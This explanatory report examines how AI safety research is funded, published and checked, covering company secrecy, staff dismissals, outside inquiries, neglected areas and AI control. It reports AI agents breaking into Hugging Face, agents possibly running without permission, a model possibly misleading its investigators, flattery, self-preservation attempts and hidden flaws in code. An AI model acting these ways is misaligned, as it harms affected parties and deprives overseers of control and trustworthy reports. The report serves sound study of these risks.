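Here h is the danger of running models at the current level for a month, k is the danger of each step to a higher level, and speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and increasing it by about 0.69 halves the danger from then on. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

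Safety knowledge grows according to the share of computing that safety research receives:

learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When safety research gets its original 5 percent of computing, the learning rate is 1. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, because the company learns some things by studying models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Suppose the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the period. Their share of computing can then fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, which raises the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout. Safety research then has nearly three times as much computing, but the learning rate rises only to about 1.36.

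The regulator can do better by providing more of the extra computing for safety early in the period. Knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger throughout, while customers value computing more later, when models are better. With this timing and the same loss to customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and H falls by nearly half, from about 1.39 to 0.71. Gan also tested rules that slowed capability research, but none lowered the probability by more than one additional percentage point.

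Gan took the 75 percent input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and neither it nor the 51 percent is a measurement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same example to study agreements to slow AI, and it also treats its numbers as judgements, not estimates. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the same policy reduces the probability to 14 percent.

How far the risk falls also depends on a judgement. The AI Futures Project thought that the risk would drop from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce it. Gan therefore assumed that safety research is quite effective, but nobody has measured how much a month of it lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the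 effect is smaller than Gan assumed, the same computing power would reduce the risk by less.

Several other assumptions are favourable. In the model, safety knowledge never goes out of date, even as AI models change, and the danger ends once AI reaches the final level. The regulator can see exactly how the company uses its chips, the company has no wish to evade the rules, and the accounting problems described above do not arise. Learning also depends on safety's share of computing, not the amount, so a company twice as large with the same share learns no faster. This helps keep the model simple but rules out the advantage of size that the argument from resources relies on.

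Whether it is better to take computing from customers or from capability research depends on what happens after the 18 months, when the company no longer needs its capability research. If all the computing this frees can serve customers, they lose a lot of service with every month of delay. Taking computing from customers is then better, because it removes about a third more danger for each unit of service they lose. If none of the freed computing can serve customers, they lose much less from delay, and taking computing from capability research is better. In Gan's main case, the better choice changes at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends.

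Slowing capability research also helps less if safety research is unproductive. If safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumed, the harm from extra months of exposure outweighs the benefit of extra time to learn. Taking a unit of computing for safety from customers then reduces danger more than taking it from capability research.

Anthropic's actual spending may change the answer. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source in every case if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the company's computing. On one reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that is not capability research, so whether Anthropic exceeds the 64 percent threshold depends on how much of its computing counts as safety research, free service or other internal use.

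## Can outsiders check and use research done under secrecy or commercial pressure?

Safety research inside a company helps other people only if they learn what it found and have reason to believe it. Even without falsifying data, an employer can reduce that benefit by choosing which questions its researchers study, holding back results, or making staff afraid to disagree. For example, suppose a company runs ten studies of a safety method, which does well in four and badly in six. If the company publishes the four successes and only two of the failures, readers will think the method works two thirds of the time, although every paper they read is accurate.

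### Who chooses the questions?

Company researchers usually cannot insist on continuing a line of work. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a Nobel Prize, is not safety research, but OpenAI also moved the safety researchers on its Superalignment team to other groups when it broke up the team.

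An employer can also influence how researchers treat a subject. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about certain topics. They suspect that companies may vet grants to universities in a similar way. Google has said that policy influence does not drive its work with universities, but a former member of its policy and public relations department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy.

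### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

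Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that researchers learn early under the new process what they can publish, which saves wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. A company could publish that many papers and still hold back the most embarrassing ones, so the total does not resolve the complaint about selection.

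The reports rely on unnamed sources and do not establish how many safety papers the rules delayed or stopped. DeepMind does publish some disappointing results, such as those from its work on sparse autoencoders. But Google does not sell sparse autoencoders, so those results hurt its business less than an unflattering study of its Gemini models might have.

Even a delay can make research less useful. AI is improving so quickly that a paper published six months late may describe a model its developer has already replaced.

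Google was also late to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, while still calling the model a "preview". Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust.

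### The dismissals at OpenAI

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had brought in outsiders to examine the incident, including staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

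OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, writing that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details of what they had done, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent its staff an internal memo about the dismissals.

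The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had given their own account a day earlier in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

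Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They argued that if conduct acceptable one month can end a career the next, nobody at the company knows what is allowed.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule while doing what they understood to be their jobs. The public evidence does not show what they shared, which rule they broke, whether OpenAI had enforced it before, or whether the sharing did any harm. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing individual employees, but because it has not disclosed these details, outsiders cannot judge whether its policies were as clear as it claims.

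No one has established how far the dismissals have discouraged disagreement. The letter is evidence of fear among staff, but the former employees who wrote it had reason to defend themselves. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff had been willing to take a public position on how fast AI should advance. A fall in the number willing to sign something similar would be better evidence of a change. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, staff could become more cautious because they would still not know which conversations with outsiders were safe.

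### How far does the comparison with tobacco hold?

Industry funding distorted research long before AI companies existed. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, the best-documented case. In 1954, after news of a link between smoking and lung cancer had hurt sales, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to help protect public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported work that produced nearly 2,600 papers.

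Much of the research the tobacco industry funded was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla use this history to identify four purposes of industry funding: to make companies look responsible, to influence universities, to steer which questions scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful in public debates.

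They then looked for signs of the same influence among computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received money directly from a large technology company. If past jobs and funding for graduate study also count, the number rises to 32. Another 16 had published on AI ethics but gave too little information about their funding to be classified.

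These figures show that financial ties were common, but they do not suggest that companies singled out the people studying their products' harms. Among all AI professors with known funding at the four universities, 48 of 83 (also 58 percent) had received company money. Abdalla and Abdalla recognise that the industry's general interest in AI may explain much of the pattern. They did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They also say they cannot prove any intent to manipulate research, because it took years of lawsuits to reveal the tobacco companies' internal documents.

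The comparison is most convincing on selective support and publication. Tobacco companies' lawyers showed a jury a list of universities that had received grants, as proof of the companies' good character. Google has similarly publicised that it produced more than 200 papers on responsible AI in one year, and DeepMind answered criticism of its new rules partly by pointing to how much it publishes. In both industries, a large amount of real research can distract from the questions that researchers were not allowed to pursue.

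The cases differ in other respects. Tobacco companies publicly disputed dangers that they accepted in private, whereas frontier developers often publish evidence against their own products. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it admitted in its InstructGPT paper that the model would usually follow harmful instructions. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than those of smoking, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

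The biggest difference between tobacco and AI research is access. Doctors could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but nobody outside a company can study its unreleased models unless the company agrees. Some ethicists recommend cutting nearly all ties between researchers and an industry with a conflict of interest. This did little harm to science in tobacco research, but it would end a good deal of useful work in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla say that critical research is almost impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They would like laws that force companies to give independent academics access.

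### What insiders can study, and what they should withhold

Company researchers can examine a model before anyone uses it, compare copies saved at different stages of training, and look for patterns in millions of real conversations. Sometimes only the company has the evidence, as in the Hugging Face incident. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the records of its agents' actions and reasoning were on OpenAI's systems. Outsiders could have learned something from the damage at Hugging Face, but very little about why the agents had caused it.

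There are also good reasons to keep some findings private. If researchers find a way round the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon, publishing it immediately would help attackers before the developer could fix the problem. It makes sense to tell the developer first, then other companies with similar models, and publish a general description later.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can apply to the same information, because a training method that helps a rival may also speed up the development of dangerous models. An outsider who cannot see the information cannot tell which reason mattered more.

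### Rivals as testers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, tested each other's models and published their findings. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. It found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

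A rival has the expertise and computing power to run difficult tests, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. The exercise also revealed weaknesses in a competitor's models, the kind of finding that DeepMind had reportedly held back. But each company needed the other's cooperation, and both had an interest in showing that the industry could check itself without new laws. The four OpenAI models were already available to the public, so Anthropic's results could not have influenced the decision to release them. Neither company appears to have disclosed any payment for the work.

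### Outside inquiries

Nonprofits have no competing product, but they have had to negotiate for the right to report their findings. METR had no right to disclose the results of its early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Its terms had improved by 2026, when it took part in several inquiries into frontier developers.

The widest of these, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by the nonprofit METR, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. In August, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra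 and Greenblatt, 2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later checked part of Anthropic's own assessment of its models. METR's more ambitious *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Inquiry | What the outsiders could see | What the company could control | Effect on the published text |
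|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning and other private information | Could redact private information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | About 1,300 records of agents at work, the agents' messages, and interviews with nine researchers | Set the dates covered, agreed the questions and could redact private information | OpenAI made some redactions and suggested changes to emphasis and tone |
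| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, only minor changes |
| METR at Anthropic | Extensive private data | Could redact private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A company's formal power over an outside review is a poor guide to how much it removed. Anthropic could have blocked Jurkovic and colleagues' review completely but redacted nothing, perhaps because the review drew on a single document. METR saw far more material, so Anthropic had more confidential information to protect. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing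 but cannot check METR's reasoning against it.

Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and one reason to do so is that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

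METR's finances give some further reassurance. It takes no payment for its assessments and refuses donations from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth during six days at OpenAI's offices. Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR does not depend on the companies for ordinary funding, but it could not do this work without access to their models and records.

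METR says in its report on the four companies that it needed good working relationships with them, and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company could also have withdrawn without the public ever learning that it had joined. METR stands by its conclusions but says that future assessments need clearer rules about what companies must disclose.

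A lab's control over the scope of an investigation can matter as much as redaction. At OpenAI, the agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Answers to the excluded questions would have been especially useful to other developers trying to prevent a similar incident. However, OpenAI let the investigators return twice after an initial two days and gave them more data each time, which led them to expand and revise their report considerably.

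The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for most of the analysis. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. More time or a model from another company would have made the inquiry more independent.

These inquiries also depend on employees who are willing to talk. The OpenAI report appeared about five weeks before news of the dismissals, but the dismissals could make the next inquiry harder if staff answer only questions that a lawyer has approved.

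Such voluntary inquiries are still far from routine. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's and is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

Outsiders can study a model without the developer's cooperation if anyone can download it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three involved no company, and all covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

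Downloadable models also let outsiders test and reuse a company's methods without seeing its systems. For example, researchers at small institutes could check sparse autoencoders because Anthropic and others had described the technique in enough detail to repeat it. Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its unreleased models, because the models and most of the evidence remain inside the company.

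## What do large laboratories leave undone, and who does it instead?

Outsiders who cannot see a company's private research can compare its publications with the problems that researchers think need solving. In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to help governments and donors avoid duplicating work that the companies would do anyway.

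They found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the one category that fitted it best.

| Area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
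| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study the flaw as biologists study disease in mice. Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact. Safety by design means building AI so that there are strong theoretical reasons, ideally a proof, to expect it to be safe.

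The zeros may be undercounts, because a paper counted only if it appeared on a company's website, or if its first author worked there and its title contained certain keywords. These rules left out Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind developed to see how well AI agents cooperate. Three more papers of that kind would have given multi-agent safety as many papers as honesty. Companies may also keep some robustness research private so that attackers cannot learn from it.

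### Why companies prefer some problems

IAPS considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: it can improve their reputation with customers and recruits, help them comply with regulation, or make their products more useful. RLHF does all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and much better at following instructions. More speculative ways of using human judgement, such as debate between AI systems, offer no quick benefit. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to neglect them, even though they belong to the most popular category in the table.

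Model organisms did badly on all three counts. News that a company has built a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage new laws. A court may also be more likely to find the company negligent if its own experiments had revealed the danger.

The main difficulty with multi-agent safety is assigning blame. If two companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is responsible, so neither has much reason to prevent it. Testing their systems together might also raise competition-law concerns. Safety by design is a long-term bet that could produce less capable systems, at least at first.

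Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three areas would probably remain neglected without outside money or effort, with two possible exceptions. Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue, and DeepMind was already doing relevant work on interacting agents. The researchers expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge from models.

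Outsiders may still need to work on a subject even when companies publish many papers about it. For example, companies have good reason to study safety evaluations, but they also have a reason to design tests that their own models will pass. Paying someone else to design the tests only partly solves this problem, because companies may prefer to hire testers who are easy to satisfy.

### Models with deliberate flaws

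The forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the team used a reward model with weaknesses that the AI could exploit, then compared how well different auditing methods helped to diagnose the problem. Anthropic followed this in November 2025 with a study of lie detection on a varied set of dishonest models. *AuditBench* (2026), which also compares auditing methods, cites that study and OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others.

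Delaney and colleagues may have underestimated how useful such models are to a company. A developer that audits its models before release needs to know whether the audit would catch a dangerous one. The most direct way to find out is to run the audit on a model with a known flaw.

Researchers now worry more about whether these models are realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites studies reporting that narrow training leaves obvious traces in a model's internal activity, and that what interpretability methods find depends heavily on how researchers created the flaw. Auditing methods that find planted flaws might therefore miss flaws that arose by accident. The same difficulty limits TrojAI's detectors.

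Outsiders have published little of this work at the main conferences either. Only 5 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 are mainly about model organisms. The true total is higher because much of the research appears on company blogs and in preprints, but universities may also neglect a subject that companies neglect.

### Agents that interact

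Testing each AI system alone can miss risks that arise when several interact. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, agents may collude to get around each agent's individual limits, pass errors along a chain, or leak private information from one task to another. Collusion would be especially damaging where a company relies on one model to supervise another.

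*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that RLHF and output filters control how one model responds to one input, so several well-behaved models can still cause harm together. Much simpler programs have already caused harm this way. In the 2010 "flash crash", interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly erase roughly a trillion dollars from the value of the American stock market.

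The forecast seems to have held up better here. Developers do not currently train agents based on language models to deal with competing or hostile agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). However, companies may be doing research that they have not yet applied to their products. The same document cites 2025 work on trustworthy interactions by Google DeepMind's Nenad Tomašev and colleagues.

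The Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, has done much to define the subject of multi-agent safety. Its researcher Lewis Hammond led a 2025 study that identified seven risk factors in systems with many agents. The foundation has some ties to the companies, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on its board when IAPS examined the field. About 2 percent of the conference papers, 45 in all, are on multi-agent safety.

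Companies have a stronger incentive to study groups of their own agents than encounters with other companies' agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were all OpenAI's, so nobody doubted who was responsible for them. If agents from three developers had caused the damage together, each developer could have blamed the other two.

### A public programme for safety by design

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public attempt to fill the gap in safety-by-design research, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI when the programme began, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

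The original plan was to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper". Experts would describe a system and its surroundings mathematically and set a limit, such as a maximum probability of harm. AI would then propose a way to run the system, along with evidence that the system would stay within the limit. The gatekeeper would allow the system to operate only if the evidence passed a check.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a machine-learning team for the programme, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive "soon by default". This made a dedicated team seem much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have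 chosen no winner.

ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work, about 30 percent of the programme's budget, to mathematical tools that AI agents can use, because it expected rich companies to develop the abilities even without its funding.

ARIA also changed its goal. Its new director, Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 ARIA considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had decided to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It then offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

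University researchers still do much of the programme's basic theory. ARIA lists projects at Tallinn University of Technology and the universities of Manchester and Kent, among others. The programme will end in late 2027, and outside support for safety by design may not last. MIRI, long a leading advocate of mathematical theories of agency, had moved away from that work by 2024 because it doubted that results would come in time.

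### Anthropic's proofs about software

Anthropic has since used AI to prove things about software on a much larger scale. With a company called Theorem, it used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to check whether it crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that a compiled program will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing every such input is impossible, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked each step. The project took a few weeks.

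People can trust such proofs without trusting Claude. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is small enough for experts to examine closely.

The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one kind of computer running Linux, and they do not show that the libraries have no other bugs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Software outside a proof can also fail. A programmer who tested a verified file-compression program found a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof (kirancodes, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about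 the technique but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

### Why these are not proofs about AI behaviour

If Anthropic proved that the software running Claude never crashes, the proof would guarantee that the program finishes its calculation, but not that the answer is safe. The software multiplies and adds the model's weights in a fixed order, so the proof could hold whatever numbers the weights contained. It would still be valid if someone replaced Claude's weights with those of a model trained to help terrorists.

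Proving things about Claude's behaviour would be hard for the same reasons that Assured Autonomy is hard to extend to chatbots. Nobody has an exact definition of harmless behaviour, and nobody wrote down the rules that a neural network follows.

Proofs about some narrower neural networks are possible. Ammann describes certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. A simple one works like this. Suppose a neural network controls generators on a power grid, and x is the difference between the grid's frequency and its target. If the network always reduces the difference by at least a fifth each second, then

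V(x) = x² and V(next x) ≤ 0.64 × V(x)

V falls by at least 36 percent every second, so the frequency moves steadily towards its target. Verifying the inequality for every x in a certain range proves that a grid starting in that range will stay in it, and doesn't require understanding how the network makes its decisions. For complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to find a suitable V and use a small, trusted program to check it.

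This guarantee about an AI system's behaviour depends on an accurate mathematical model of the grid and a numerical measure of danger, and there is no equivalent of either for a conversation about chemistry or a user's marriage.

Anthropic's proofs therefore do not contradict the 2024 forecast. IAPS had classed the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks separately, outside its 80 papers. The work is still AI safety research in the broader sense, because it reduces the harm people can do with AI that is good at hacking. It also fits the usefulness incentive, since customers will pay for a model that can write reliable software.

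ARIA and Anthropic are now both using AI to verify ordinary software. ARIA may do more good by funding open tools and work on systems that contain neural networks, because frontier developers already have commercial reasons to verify code. Dalrymple expected those developers to use ARIA's tools to train their models too, so the programme could help make AI more capable as well as safer.

### Harm from products in use

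The 2024 classification covered the development of safe models and left out most of what happens after people start using them. Strauss and colleagues looked for research on this later stage among generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers dealt with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or other high-stakes subjects. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety.

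The companies neglected some subjects more than others. After adjusting for authorship, the study found 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy took up about twice as large a share of the companies' research. Misinformation took up a smaller share of the companies' research than of the universities', with 8 company papers and 53 university papers. Customers soon notice when a chatbot invents facts, but the misinformation it helps to spread may do the most harm to people who never used it.

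No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four examined the filters and moderation systems that companies put around their models. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they will have missed papers that used different ones. Their data end in March 2025, before the large experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, several of whom work at Stanford.

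Universities did only slightly better than companies, partly because they lack data. Outside researchers mostly have public incident reports and old collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of company records and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. They also propose protecting companies from some legal liability, because records that reveal harm could otherwise be used in a lawsuit.

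### What would have happened without the large laboratories?

A company adds less to safety research when it hires people who would have studied safety anyway, and hiring them can even reduce the research available to others. Suppose a professor and two students produce five safety studies a year and publish them all. The professor joins a company and contributes to seven a year, of which the company publishes three. The students move to other subjects, and the university replaces the professor with someone who does not study safety. The total rises from five studies a year to seven, but the number that outsiders can read falls from five to three.

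There is little public evidence on hiring. Strauss and colleagues say that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, but they did not measure this. They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities in their sample. If people who move to a company mostly stop working with their old colleagues, universities lose those collaborations as well as the researchers' time.

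Companies also support researchers they do not employ. DeepMind ran a competition for new ways to make models forget information, and more than a thousand teams entered. Other organisations led most of the conference safety papers that had a DeepMind author. OpenAI helped fund Britain's Alignment Project. Some of these researchers would have worked on safety without the companies, but many would have lacked money, computing power or an experienced adviser.

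Independent groups have also given companies ideas. The clearest recent case is AI control, which guards against systems that work against their developers. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research set out the approach in a paper first released in December 2023. In one of their methods, a weaker model that people trust checks code written by a more capable model for hidden flaws.

For example, a capable model might write 1,000 pieces of code and hide a flaw in five of them. The trusted model ranks all 1,000 by how suspicious they look, and people inspect the top 20. If four of the five flawed pieces are in that group, people catch 80 percent of the flaws while reading 2 percent of the code.

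IAPS found no company papers on control and knew of no planned regulation that would encourage such papers. It expected companies to take up the idea if outsiders showed it was promising. By July 2026, frontier developers were using monitors internally, and the British institute was testing ways to defeat them. The companies might have built monitors without Redwood, since researchers had already used models to help people evaluate other models. But Redwood probably led them to do so sooner and gave them a better way to test the monitors.

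Ideas have also moved from the large laboratories to outsiders. Anthropic pioneered model organisms, and outsiders now build and criticise them. In sparse autoencoder research, Anthropic described the problem and an outside group focused on the solution sooner. Without the large laboratories, research that needs a frontier model or millions of users would have suffered most, while research on small models and mathematical theory would have suffered much less. The latter might even have gained, because the people whom companies hired could have worked on it instead.

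### How to tell displacement from addition

Researchers could get better evidence of what grants achieve by comparing people who barely won one with people who barely missed out. Suppose 40 teams just above the cut-off publish 60 safety papers in three years, and 40 similar teams just below it publish 45. The grants added about 15 papers, but counting everything the winners published would credit the funder with all 60. The Alignment Project and company fellowships could support such a study if they kept their reviewers' scores and tracked the unsuccessful applicants.

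Hiring is harder to study because companies do not choose people at random. One approach is to follow researchers who received similar job offers and compare those who accepted with those who stayed at a university. The study should count their unpublished work as well as their papers, and check what happened to their students and whether the university filled the vacant post with another safety researcher. Companies would have to share their lists of offers, and perhaps let an independent group assess the unpublished work under a confidentiality agreement.

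Comparing subjects would show whether companies attract outside researchers or drive them away. For example, outside papers might rise from 20 to 50 a year on a subject that companies have entered, and from 20 to 35 on a similar subject that they have ignored. The extra 15 papers would suggest that the companies drew people in. This evidence would be weaker if the companies had chosen the subject because outsiders were already making rapid progress on it.

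Sudden closures also help test whether others will take up work that a large organization drops. After OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, Jan Leike announced plans to continue research on AI-assisted safety at Anthropic. This suggests that some of the work did not depend on OpenAI, although it moved to another rich company. The competition that ARIA cancelled may be more informative, because no applicant received the money. If most of the teams found other funding and did the work, ARIA was right that it could spend the £18 million better elsewhere. If they gave up and the companies did not produce the abilities that Dalrymple expected, the decision left a gap.
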